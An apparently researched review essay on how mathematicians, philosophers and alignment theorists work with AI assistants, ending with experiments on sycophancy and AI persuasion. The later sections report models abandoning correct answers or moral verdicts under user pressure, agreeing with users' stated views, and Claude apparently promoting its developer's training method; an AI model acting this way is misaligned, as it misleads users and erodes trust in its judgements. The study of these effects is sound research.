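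An early version contained a false lemma. Chang divides each sequence of numbers into alternating stretches, "bursts" and "gaps", and according to the lemma, a gap never has length 2. Claude had correctly proved that a gap has length 1 when the burst before it ends in a certain way, but then assumed that every burst ends that way. When asked to verify the lemma, both models checked the algebra, which was correct, but not whether it covered every case, so the error survived several rounds of checking. Chang eventually asked whether it did, and a short computation showed that the sequence starting from 3 has a gap of length 2.

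Chang concludes that users should ask a checker about the scope of a claim as well as its steps. This also seems like good advice for conceptual work, where an argument may hold for the examples its author had in mind but fail for others. The second model, GPT, was still useful. For instance, it noticed that Claude had been using three different quantities interchangeably. But it also reported an error in a correct result because it had overlooked a condition in the statement.

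No mathematician outside the project appears to have published an assessment of the results. Chang says that such a programme would ordinarily require graduate-level expertise in number theory, whereas he acted mainly as a moderator. Some details need checking. He reports that about 19% of gaps in typical sequences have length 2 or more, but under the lemma that replaced the false one, half of them should, though the two figures may measure different things. Until specialists examine the manuscript, it is better evidence about how the models make mistakes than about the Collatz conjecture.

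### Routine help and mathematical ideas

The projects described so far each produced a paper, so they are weak evidence of how useful AI is in an ordinary week of research. In *Large Language Models in Math*, the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) estimates that language models speed up his everyday research by no more than about 15%. They write code for examples, format documents, draw diagrams and find papers, but these tasks never took up much of his time. By the speedup formula, AI would have to eliminate tasks that took up 13% of his hours to speed him up by 15%, if it helped in no other way. His research is limited mainly by his own understanding, which depends mostly on how long he has thought about the mathematics.

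He finds the models poor at explaining papers, since their summaries can leave out a condition without which the main result is false. They are better at sanity checks. When he isn't sure about a statement, he writes out a self-contained version, sends it to a model and takes a break, because a serious answer can take up to three hours. He can see at a glance whether the answer is a simple counterexample or a standard proof. If it is instead a long argument for the statement, he has to check it, which may not be worth the time. Writing the question down often clears up the problem before he sends it.

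Pixton has had little success using models on hard problems. In one case a model produced a proof in four steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed, and the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them before finding a better argument himself, and thinks he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest. Many of his questions are open-ended, such as finding a good formula for some quantity, and he thinks models have more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a given statement.

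Pixton wrote a similar account in August 2025, when searching the literature by meaning instead of keywords already worked well for him. In 2026, he says, some interactions with AI became a net benefit to his understanding of mathematics, though he still considers this benefit relatively small. He warns that other mathematicians may have quite different experiences. His account is valuable because he had no particular success to report.

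### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results, including claims about famous problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, the proof-checking program. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were published without full verification.

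OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised 14 others. It says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones, in the proofs not formalized in Lean.

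Many mathematicians complained that they couldn't understand the texts. In *Those OpenAI Math Results*, Weinberg (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the work "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" but thought there was a lot to learn from it. A mathematician writing in Information Age (*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026) says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it dismissed at least one prominent result as a hallucination, but that answer is no substitute for checking the result. The papers varied in quality, and one mathematician thought the ones he looked at were better than others at citing earlier work.

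The manuscripts could have been easier to use. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published two months earlier, people had prepared the manuscripts with the model, and every argument had a Lean proof. Doing the same for 372 groups of results would have taken far more human work, and OpenAI left much of that work to readers. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion.

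### What a correct proof leaves undone

A proof that Lean accepts can still rest on the wrong definitions. Guan and Yogev could have weakened their definition until their construction satisfied it, and a proof checker would have accepted the proof. But the weaker property would not have protected anyone from the attacker.

Voting theory has simpler examples. Take again the definition on which a ballot is honest if the voter ticks everyone they prefer to any candidate they have ticked. Suppose that a voter ranks A above B and B above C. Then there is a neat theorem:

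*Whatever the other voters do, some honest ballot serves this voter at least as well as any dishonest one.*

To prove it, start with a dishonest ballot. If A isn't ticked, tick A. This can change the winner only to A. If C is ticked, remove the tick. This can change the winner only from C to somebody better. Neither change can hurt the voter, and the resulting ballot is honest, since it has a tick for A, perhaps one for B and none for C. (The proof assumes a fixed rule for breaking ties.)

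A program could check every step of the proof. But the voter still has to choose strategically between two honest ballots, and the proof assumes that its definition of honesty captures the kind people care about.

Judging whether a result matters is also separate from proving it. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, and suggested that the model had posed them. A true answer to such a question may be useful, but someone still has to find a use for it. In a related problem in Chang's project, one unproved conjecture was at first treated as a modest final step, and he and the models concluded only after sustained work that it was about as hard as the Collatz conjecture itself. The partial results could all have been correct without bringing the proof any closer.

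In *A Human-AI Collaborative Workflow for Mathematical Discovery*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) have people formulate the problem and its assumptions. The model proposes theorems and looks for proofs or contradictions, and the researchers test its suggestions on examples before trying to prove them. In their experience a model can generate many conjectures, but choosing one that is important and feasible still takes expert judgement.

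Research on AI provides another example. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents open-ended research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results. Researchers may judge too harshly when someone else answers their question. Still, working code doesn't show that an experiment was worth running or that it supports the conclusion.

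### Missing failures

Most case reports come from researchers who succeeded with AI, because those who fail usually don't write about it. Suppose that 1,000 mathematicians each spend a week trying to solve a hard problem with an assistant, and 20 succeed. If each success saves ten weeks, the group has spent 1,000 weeks to save 200. Readers who see only the 20 reports will conclude that AI reduces eleven weeks of work to one.

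Selection also makes it hard to tell which techniques work. Many of the Gemini successes involved repeated refinement, but the failures may have involved just as much. Woodruff and colleagues can show that their techniques are compatible with success, but they would have to compare the successes with the failed attempts to show that the techniques help. Li and colleagues record representative failed routes, and Dobriban describes his dead ends, but both accounts come from projects that succeeded.

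According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. If each of the 372 groups answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because a group may cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out minor successes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show mathematicians where the model is weak. Willison (2026) similarly noted that, for the ten results from August, OpenAI gave the cost of finding the solutions but not the number of problems on which it had spent as much without success.

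In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the list's maintainer explained that he marked a problem "open" when he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This was useful help with the literature, but the announcement made it sound like original mathematics.

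Choosing the problems in advance avoids much of the selective reporting. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten problems in a set written by outside experts, so that readers could see every attempt. Philosophers could also choose their questions in advance and publish everything the assistant produced. They would still have to agree on which attempts had succeeded, whereas mathematicians can check the proofs.

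## How philosophers and alignment theorists work with AI

Philosophers and alignment theorists use AI assistants to find papers, try out ideas, check drafts and sometimes write most of an article. Unlike mathematicians, they usually have no proof to check. Most evidence about their methods comes from their own descriptions, and hardly any of them have compared the results with what they would have produced without AI.

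### What philosophers wanted from a model in 2024

*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments about how they think and what they made of language models. Those with little or no experience of the models tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some thought the models were useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but none were convinced that the models could reliably help with the intellectually demanding parts of their work. The philosophers called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly".

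The philosophers said their ideas usually begin with a puzzle they notice while reading or talking to someone. A good colleague has views and defends them, takes other people's ideas seriously, and may lead the conversation somewhere nobody had planned. The models set out all sides of a question without judging between them. When a philosopher pointed out a problem, they apologised and offered a correction that sounded convincing but didn't address it. Several philosophers found it easy to talk a model into contradicting itself. The models also waited to be given a problem, which is little help to someone still working out what the problem is.

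Ye and colleagues attribute these complaints to the models of the time being low in selfhood and initiative. *Selfhood* means having lasting views and memories, making judgments consistent with them, and changing them only for a reason. *Initiative* means setting goals of one's own, which may differ from the user's. A colleague has plenty of selfhood and as much initiative as the conversation calls for. A book counts as high in initiative because its author pursued their own aims regardless of what the reader wanted. Ye and colleagues propose three roles that would make up for these shortcomings, illustrated here with a draft that defends approval voting.

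| Role | Selfhood | Initiative | What it might do with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocutor | High | High | Argue over several sessions that honesty matters little in a voting method, and ask why the author cares about it |
| Monitor | Low | High | Point out that the author chose to define honesty by rankings, and list approaches that start elsewhere |
| Respondent | High | Low | React as a committed supporter of a rival voting method would |

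The Respondent can be useful even when it agrees with the argument. If a model arguing for a repugnant view cites the argument in its favor, the author may need to state more clearly what the argument does not support.

Ye and colleagues did not test whether any of the roles would help. Some obstacles would remain even with a better model, because several philosophers wanted to make the important judgements in their work themselves, and some found it disruptive to put a half-formed idea into words, which any chat tool requires.

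Some of the complaints are now out of date. Many assistants can keep memories between sessions, and agents can work from stored notes. The complaint about blandness is weaker too, at least for single answers, since participants in Meng and colleagues' 2025 study rated GPT-4.5's answers above the philosophers'. A user can ask for a firm opinion, or for questions instead of answers, although a model may drop an opinion it adopted on request as soon as the user objects.

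The complaint about superficial corrections has held up better. GPT-5 Pro, for example, gave Dobriban increasingly complicated repairs, and philosophers often can't prove that a repair has failed. Initiative is harder to assess. Agents now work on assigned tasks for hours, but a colleague with initiative would also notice if the task was the wrong one.

### Developing an idea in conversation

The most common way to use an assistant is probably just to talk to it. In *Have Pen, Laptop, and ChatGPT, Will Publish*, Licon (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which he gives ChatGPT particular roles in his writing process. He calls the result "neither purely human nor AI-written". This accurately describes much current practice, but not how much better or worse the philosophy becomes.

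Experienced users disagree about how long a conversation should be. In 2024, Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment theory, said he would write many pages about a topic, occasionally pressing enter, and mostly skim or ignore the replies because they were bad. Sometimes he asked Claude to organise the ideas into an outline or turn them into mathematics, again with mostly poor results. Another user answered that long conversations had never worked for them, and that they instead ask one question, reword it and run it several times.

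With the second method, a mistake in one answer can't affect the next. But each new attempt also starts without a record of what the user has ruled out, so the model may keep offering the same unsuitable idea. A reasonable compromise is to work out the question in a long conversation, then ask it in a new one with a short summary of the ideas that failed.

Users can also credit a conversation for thinking they did themselves. Pixton found that writing out a mathematical question often cleared it up before he sent it. Someone who types ten pages about a philosophical problem may understand it better afterwards, even if every reply was useless. A fair test would therefore compare the conversation with ten pages of private notes rather than with doing nothing.

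Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, criticised philosophers in large departments who prefer to work alone with Claude or ChatGPT when they might have two dozen colleagues to talk to. As a practical point, the objection fits what Ye and colleagues heard, which was that the puzzle often came from a colleague in the first place. Philosophers might lose this source of puzzles if they use a model to replace conversations with colleagues, but not if they use it between them.

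### Surveying an unfamiliar literature

Searching for papers has a partial check, because people and programs can find out whether a paper exists. Himmelreich and Meyer, in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, introduced a tool in February 2026 that takes advantage of this. PhilLit runs on Claude and is meant for philosophers who need to understand a debate outside their own area. The user enters a topic or question, and the tool works roughly as follows:

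1. It searches academic databases, including PhilPapers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and several general indexes of research.
2. It compares every bibliographic detail, such as the author, year and page numbers, with database records, and deletes any detail it can't confirm.
3. It produces an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised by debates and positions, and an annotated bibliography that the user can import into reference software.

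A reference may lack a volume number, but Himmelreich and Meyer say that nothing in the bibliography will be invented. They intend a review as a starting point for reading, not as text to paste into an article. A review costs $9 to $13 on average for users who pay per use.

The check covers whether a paper exists and whether the reference is right, but not whether the overview describes the paper correctly or leaves out an important one. Suppose a review of strategic voting cites a real article as defending approval voting, when the article only defends it against one objection. The reference would pass the check. The user would have to open the article to notice the error, and someone new to the debate might not think to do so.

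Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't know how good the reviews are in practice. They planned two validation studies in which philosophers would assess reviews of topics they already know well. This is the right way to find omissions, because only an expert is likely to notice them. But the tool is intended for newcomers, who may ask vaguer questions than experts do, so the ratings could be somewhat too favourable.

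The announcement drew 75 comments, many of them debating whether philosophers should want such a tool at all. One commenter, Alexei Kazakov, considered reading philosophy one of the joys of the job rather than a chore to hand over. Richard Chappell replied that he loves writing and discussing philosophy but not searching for literature, and would gladly leave parts of the search to the tools if they proved good enough. Himmelreich added that his own searches take too much time and still miss papers that he discovers months later.

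As that last remark suggests, a philosopher could test the tool by running it on the topic of an article they have already finished, then counting the relevant papers that only the tool found and those that only their own search found. A commenter called Michel raised the concern that people may miss fewer papers while they still use their old methods alongside the tool, but more once they rely on the tool alone. This test wouldn't reveal that problem.

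### Checking drafts and decoding referees

An assistant can also work on material that the philosopher has already written or received. In February 2026, Butterfill gave colleagues at the University of Warwick a ten-minute guide to what is easily possible with AI (*AI in Philosophy Research*, 2026). He himself uses it to search for new sources and find passages within them, to convert handwriting and recorded talks into text, and to check drafts. He doesn't find it useful for writing content, completing his sentences or summarising. He now writes more slowly and makes more notes by hand.

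To check a draft against its sources, he recommends running an agent in a loop instead of using a chat. The philosopher first works out an example of the result they want for one source, such as a list of sentences in the draft that claim more than the source supports. The agent then repeats the procedure for every other source. If there are too many results to review easily, the agent can reduce them to a prioritized, annotated list. Handling one source at a time also keeps the amount of text manageable, since the model needs everything a person would need for the same job.

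The philosopher can check each reported mismatch in a minute or two by comparing two passages. Mismatches that the agent missed take longer to find. To estimate how many it misses, the philosopher can plant deliberate errors in a copy of the draft before running the loop. If the agent finds only six of ten, the philosopher knows not to treat a clean report as proof that the draft is accurate.

Butterfill also uses AI to interpret baffling comments from referees. He asks the model for several things the referee might have meant, much as he might discuss the comment with a co-author. Suppose a referee writes, about an article on approval voting, "honesty is doing too much work here". The referee could mean that the definition of an honest ballot lets in too many ballots, that the author uses "honesty" in two senses, or that the author has never explained why voters should care about honesty,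 and each reading calls for a different revision.

The model has no access to what the referee was thinking, so the readings it suggests are guesses. But the author can compare them with the rest of the report and ask which would be most damaging if true. Without this check, the author may choose the one that is easiest to answer.

An assistant can try to predict reactions to a text before it goes out, which is close to the Respondent role. *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI* (Daily Nous, 2026) describes a trial in which Kelly Truelove had ChatGPT read the announcement of PhilLit and predict the comments, then read the real comments and explain why its prediction didn't match them. This was a single attempt, and blog comments are not referee reports, but the experiment is easy to copy. An author can ask for the five most likely objections, put the list aside, and compare it with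 the referee reports when they arrive.

Butterfill thinks philosophers can learn from chess, where people have worked with strong AI for longer. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, has said that in 2019 it was clear which players had been using the new neural-network programs, and that the programs improved his own understanding of the game. Carlsen could see whether his new ideas won games, but a philosopher whose understanding seems to have improved after a month with an assistant has no comparable way to check.

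### Keeping a record of the argument

The transcript of a long conversation with an assistant mixes good arguments with bad ones. Clay and Ontiveros designed Pensatura, which keeps separate records of premises and support, to store arguments so that they can be reused and challenged in later inquiries. All the information about the system comes from its builders, and an AI helped write the announcement.

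The table shows how such a record might look for the argument about honest ballots. The example is invented and doesn't come from Pensatura.

| Entry | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | A ballot is honest if the voter ticks everyone they prefer to any candidate they have ticked | Try the definition on familiar cases |
| Premise 2 | With three candidates, some honest ballot always serves a voter at least as well as any dishonest one | Proof in Lean |
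| Support claim | If both premises hold, voters never need to think strategically | Look for a case where the premises hold and voters still need strategy |
| Conclusion | Approval voting frees voters from strategy | – |
| Objection | A voter may have two honest ballots and need strategy to choose between them | Work through an example |

The objection challenges the support claim but neither premise. In ordinary prose, a reader who had checked the theorem might well overlook this gap. The record gives the step its own line, so somebody has to defend it, and Lean checks only the second line.

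Clay says the system also keeps rival interpretations of a source and distinguishes what an author argued from improvements to the argument. This matters in philosophy, where a critic can refute a position that nobody held. The aim is to give answers to people who have decisions to make. In one of Clay's examples, an AI company has to decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own tests. How much a passed test should count depends on how the tests were designed, and the company's decision also depends on ethical premises about risk and responsibility.

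The record may grow too large for people to check in full. Clay reports using about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day and expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Much of this is presumably the system rereading its own material, but even a thousandth of the present amount would add about fifteen long books a day to the record. People could check only the parts that a particular conclusion depends on, and they would have to trust the system to identify those parts correctly.

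Justin Weinberg, who edits the blog that carried the announcement, has doubts about treating philosophy as a way of producing answers. Even people who share the builders' aim can't yet tell whether Pensatura achieves it. Clay asks philosophers to help work out when Pensatura's philosophy would count as a success. Without some agreement on that, a more impressive record wouldn't be evidence that its conclusions were better.

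### An article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026 a controversy broke out because the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* had knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. The listed author is Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the writing and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. The acknowledgements at the end of the article mention Claude's role.

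Goldstein contributed substantially by choosing what to argue for, deciding when the article was finished, and catching at least some of the mistakes. Assistants have their weakest record on these kinds of judgement. The article therefore shows that an expert can produce publishable philosophy while leaving most of the writing to Claude, but not that Claude could have produced it for someone without his expertise. A prompt-by-prompt account, like the one Fortnow gave of his theorem, would make their contributions easier to judge.

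Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, describes the reaction as a "minor furor" and reports the reasons on each side. Goldstein wants to discover important truths and thinks people discover more of them when they use AI well. The journal's editor hoped the case would prompt arguments about policy. Later the same month, the journal decided to strictly limit AI in the articles it publishes. One of its associate editors explained that journals spread new knowledge but also identify talented researchers and give them credentials.

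The second function is a reason to turn down even excellent AI-written articles, so the new policy isn't a judgment of the quality of Goldstein's article. A dispute about publishing and research integrity isn't one either. Experts could judge the philosophy by rating the article alongside others from the same journal without knowing which one Claude had written, but most experts will already know.

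Other philosophers would accept such articles. In Delo's *Strokovna revija*, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* asks why a journal should reject an article if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the standard. Eva, Hadsell and Huitt propose in *Publishing Robots* that every AI manuscript should have at least one human sponsor, who could answer for the argument. This would partly supply the responsibility that Meng and colleagues' participants found missing from AI philosophy.

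Few philosophers have described the AI's part in their work in as much detail as Goldstein, so other cases are hard to count. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran detection software on a sample of 11,954 philosophy papers from 2021 to 2026. The share of text above his threshold rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), he cautions that the figure depends on the software used and on how many false alarms one accepts.

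Such software responds to wording, so it may flag a philosopher who had all the ideas and asked an assistant to improve the English, and miss one who took the central objection from an assistant and wrote it up by hand. The 12% is a rough measure of AI-written prose and weak evidence of who did the philosophical work. The extra prose also makes work for others, since an author may save weeks by leaving the checking to the referees. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, mentions journals flooded with AI-generated submissions.

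### Early experiments in alignment theory

Alignment theorists were experimenting with these methods as early as 2023. That year a participant in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to write a reply to a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the essay, Christiano asks whether an AI that doesn't share human goals might still be a good successor to humanity. The experiment was part of a project on "cyborgism", which means using language models to extend a person's thinking while giving the models as little control as possible.

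The participant first used a base model, which has been pre-trained but not post-trained to be a helpful assistant. It generated many short continuations of a text, and the participant picked the interesting ones. In one run the model imitated Christiano, and in another it simulated a panel of thinkers from different fields. The participant then used ChatGPT to summarise books, break the essay into questions and sub-questions, and draft the reply.

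The base model was good at suggesting directions, but it invented an author called "Genersurzenko, V.". ChatGPT explained some unclear points about simulated civilisations surprisingly well. It was poor at planning the reply, and it was hard to get real criticism from it, so the participant had to supply the direction and do most of the reasoning. The participant also admitted not knowing two of the summarised books, both by the philosopher Derek Parfit, well enough to judge the summaries, which is the same problem a newcomer has with an AI-written literature review.

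The models are now obsolete, but it still makes sense to separate finding ideas from assessing them. A user who wants variety can ask for many short suggestions in separate runs, then examine a few slowly.

### Collaborators instead of interns

Demski's complaints about his conversations with Claude were part of a broader argument in 2024 that developers should build collaborative tools for alignment researchers instead of autonomous ones. He compared the assistants of the time to a nervous intern who rushes off to write a report at the first hint of a request. His brother, for example, told a chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, and got a list of general advice before he had finished explaining the specific game he had in mind. A collaborator would have asked what kind of game it was.

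Demski proposed pairing alignment researchers with engineers who would build tools for them and improve the tools in response to their feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is too crude for this. In the system he imagined, a researcher would

1. highlight a faulty passage in an answer,
2. choose or write a correction,
3. choose or write a change to the principles that guide the model,
4. look at examples of how the change would affect other answers, and revise it until the effects were right.

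The fourth step matters because a correction can have unintended effects. Demski noticed that Claude kept proposing Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic had used to train it, as the solution to whatever alignment problem they were discussing. He suspected that training meant to teach Claude facts about itself had also led it to promote the method. Theorists who ask an assistant to compare safety proposals should watch for this kind of preference, for example by removing company and method names first.

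Demski also wanted the researchers in each pair to have their own approach to alignment. If somebody's whole plan is to use AI to speed up alignment research, it isn't clear what research the AI should speed up. A reader objected that a good collaborator would help people who make AI more powerful just as much as those who make it safe, and that the first group is larger. Demski agreed that this was a worry and recommended training the tools on feedback from safety researchers. That might favour safety work somewhat, but skill at turning vague ideas into precise ones is useful for both kinds of work.

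Part of his evidence was that he found Claude useful for programming but useless for philosophy, although both involve translating ordinary language into something more exact. He acknowledged that this contrast may only reflect his own skill levels, since models help beginners more than experts and he may be a better alignment theorist than programmer.

### Agent foundations in 2026

Newer reports describe a similar contrast. In 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong posted the question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that tries to define mathematically what an agent is and what it would mean for one to be aligned. The user hoped that AI systems could search for insights and explain them to skilled people, as well as prove theorems.

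One researcher said that a colleague tries to hand something to a language model about once a day. The models work best as an improved search engine, bringing up known facts that bear on the problem. Occasionally they combine a few such facts into a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new they are almost always useless, because they produce words that sound relevant but don't make sense together. Claude had, however, dramatically sped up the same team's coding, though its taste in code was mediocre.

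When someone asked whether the recent models Fable and Sol were any different, the researcher's side said they were still testing them, but that the new models were clearly better at what earlier ones already did fairly well. The person who asked had seen no significant difference on theoretical work, but admitted to having become lazy about testing. The verdict "almost always useless" therefore applies mainly to earlier models, and both sides considered the question still open for the newer ones.

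The gap between coding and theory has at least two explanations. One is that code can be checked, which makes it easier to train the models and correct their mistakes. The other, which a reader suggested in response to Demski, is that alignment theory is a small field with little text to learn from. The second explanation implies that giving the model the relevant papers should help, and some developers have built chatbots that look up alignment articles before answering. The first implies that the papers would improve the model's references more than its reasoning.

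The mathematical case reports give some support to the first explanation. Dobriban's problem was also highly specialised, and GPT-5 Pro suggested techniques he didn't know. But those techniques came from a large, well-documented neighbouring field, and alignment theorists often have no such field to draw on. A fairer test would be to give a current model a folder of the best papers on one problem in agent foundations, ask it for new definitions, and have researchers who didn't take part look for counterexamples.

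## Experiments on how AI changes its users' judgement

Philosophers who describe their work with an assistant can report their questions and the answers they got, but they may not notice whether the assistant has changed how they judge an argument. Experimenters can find out by giving similar people different kinds of help and comparing their judgements. They can also change one detail about the user and see whether the assistant's verdict changes.

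### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like answers that agree with them. In preference training, a common kind of post-training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred one. If the raters favour agreement even slightly, the model learns to agree.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Before preference training, these models are fine-tuned to imitate example answers. After fine-tuning, their scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

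One test covers opinions about philosophy, politics and language research. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model which of two positions it supports. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the user's view.

| Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
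| OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Preference training accounts for about a third of Tülu 3's increase here, so the case against it is weaker than in the overall averages. OLMo 3's largest increase came even later, in a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, not approval. Approval may also have had an effect earlier, since fine-tuning would pass the habit on if some of the example answers came from models trained on human ratings.

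Preference training played a larger role in another test. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured how much more often a model endorses a choice when the user has already settled on it. For a larger OLMo model, preference training raised this difference from 19 to 42 points. Sycophancy probably has several sources, so developers are unlikely to remove it by correcting only the human ratings.

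### Verdicts that depend on the user

Even when a question has no correct answer, experimenters can test whether a model's answer depends on who is asking. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses 300 questions from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Each comes with a user profile that expresses an opinion, and the model counts as sycophantic if it picks the matching answer. This includes cases where the model would have picked the same answer without the profile, so the score partly measures coincidental agreement.

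*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this problem by presenting both opposing views. The tested model agreed with one side of the cats-or-dogs question 100% of the time and with the other 95%, so it was agreeing with the user. On vegetarianism it agreed with one side 85% of the time and never with the other, which suggests a stable opinion. A philosopher could test the argument about honest ballots the same way, submitting it once as their own and once as an opponent's, in separate conversations, to see whether the assistant rates it equally strong.

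Other tests measure how models respond when the user pushes back. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) counts how many turns pass before a model changes its stance in a debate and how often it changes. But changing one's mind is reasonable if the other person has made a good point, so Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used replies that contain no argument. They gave eleven recent models 240 short stories about everyday conduct and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The user then added one line, and the model answered again. As a control, they ran the same conversation without that line.

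The table shows how many percentage points more often four of the models changed their verdict than in the control.

| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 didn't change its position. Across the models, resistance to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to resistance to the other, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

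The models were much easier to sway on questions they had answered inconsistently. Huang and Zhang measured consistency by asking each question 21 times beforehand. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's answers were most divided, the user's opinion changed its verdict 91.7 percentage points more often than in the control. On stories where it had given the same answer every time, the difference was still 17.5 points. In one such story, somebody cleans an open wound with water. The model had judged this acceptable all 21 times, but judged it wrong after the user said it was.

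An unsure model can sensibly give some weight to another opinion, but hardly this much. A model's answers probably vary on contested philosophical questions, so philosophers should expect more sycophancy than the averages. This prediction extrapolates from everyday morality, and the figure for uncertain cases is based on very few stories.

Huang and Zhang also ran the test on arithmetic problems. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated and corrected a wrong answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often dropped a correct one without showing any new work. On a moral question, a user would see only that the model had changed its answer.

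Newer models may have learned to resist certain phrases rather than pressure in general. Parikh asked 106 models to answer yes or no about 20 choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. They said yes to the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. Ending the question with "right?" reduced this to 41%, with the newest models resisting most, but ending it with "maybe?" raised it to 68%. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by an average of 24 points, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Naming a cat is very different from answering a philosophical question, but the results suggest that resisting one obvious leading question is not enough reason to trust an assistant.

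An assistant's memory can have a similar effect to stating an opinion, because it may already contain the user's views. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Staiman and Zhou describe a 2026 study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Adding information about the user often made models more agreeable, and condensed memory profiles had the largest effect for three of the five models tested. One model showed no significant change. Staiman and Zhou recommend asking the same question in a temporary chat without memory and comparing the answers, but they report no test of how well this works.

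Some evidence supports simpler remedies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which phrasing a view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning also reduces sycophancy but can hide what remains. On subjective questions, a model that still sided with the user could build a one-sided case, which a philosopher might mistake for independent support.

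These tests measure how models behave and don't show whether users believe a flattering verdict. Yang and colleagues cite experiments with people in which sycophantic models misled novices who were solving problems and made participants' attitudes more extreme and overconfident.

### Persuasion

An assistant can also lead people away from their own view. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

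AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved them.

| Persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

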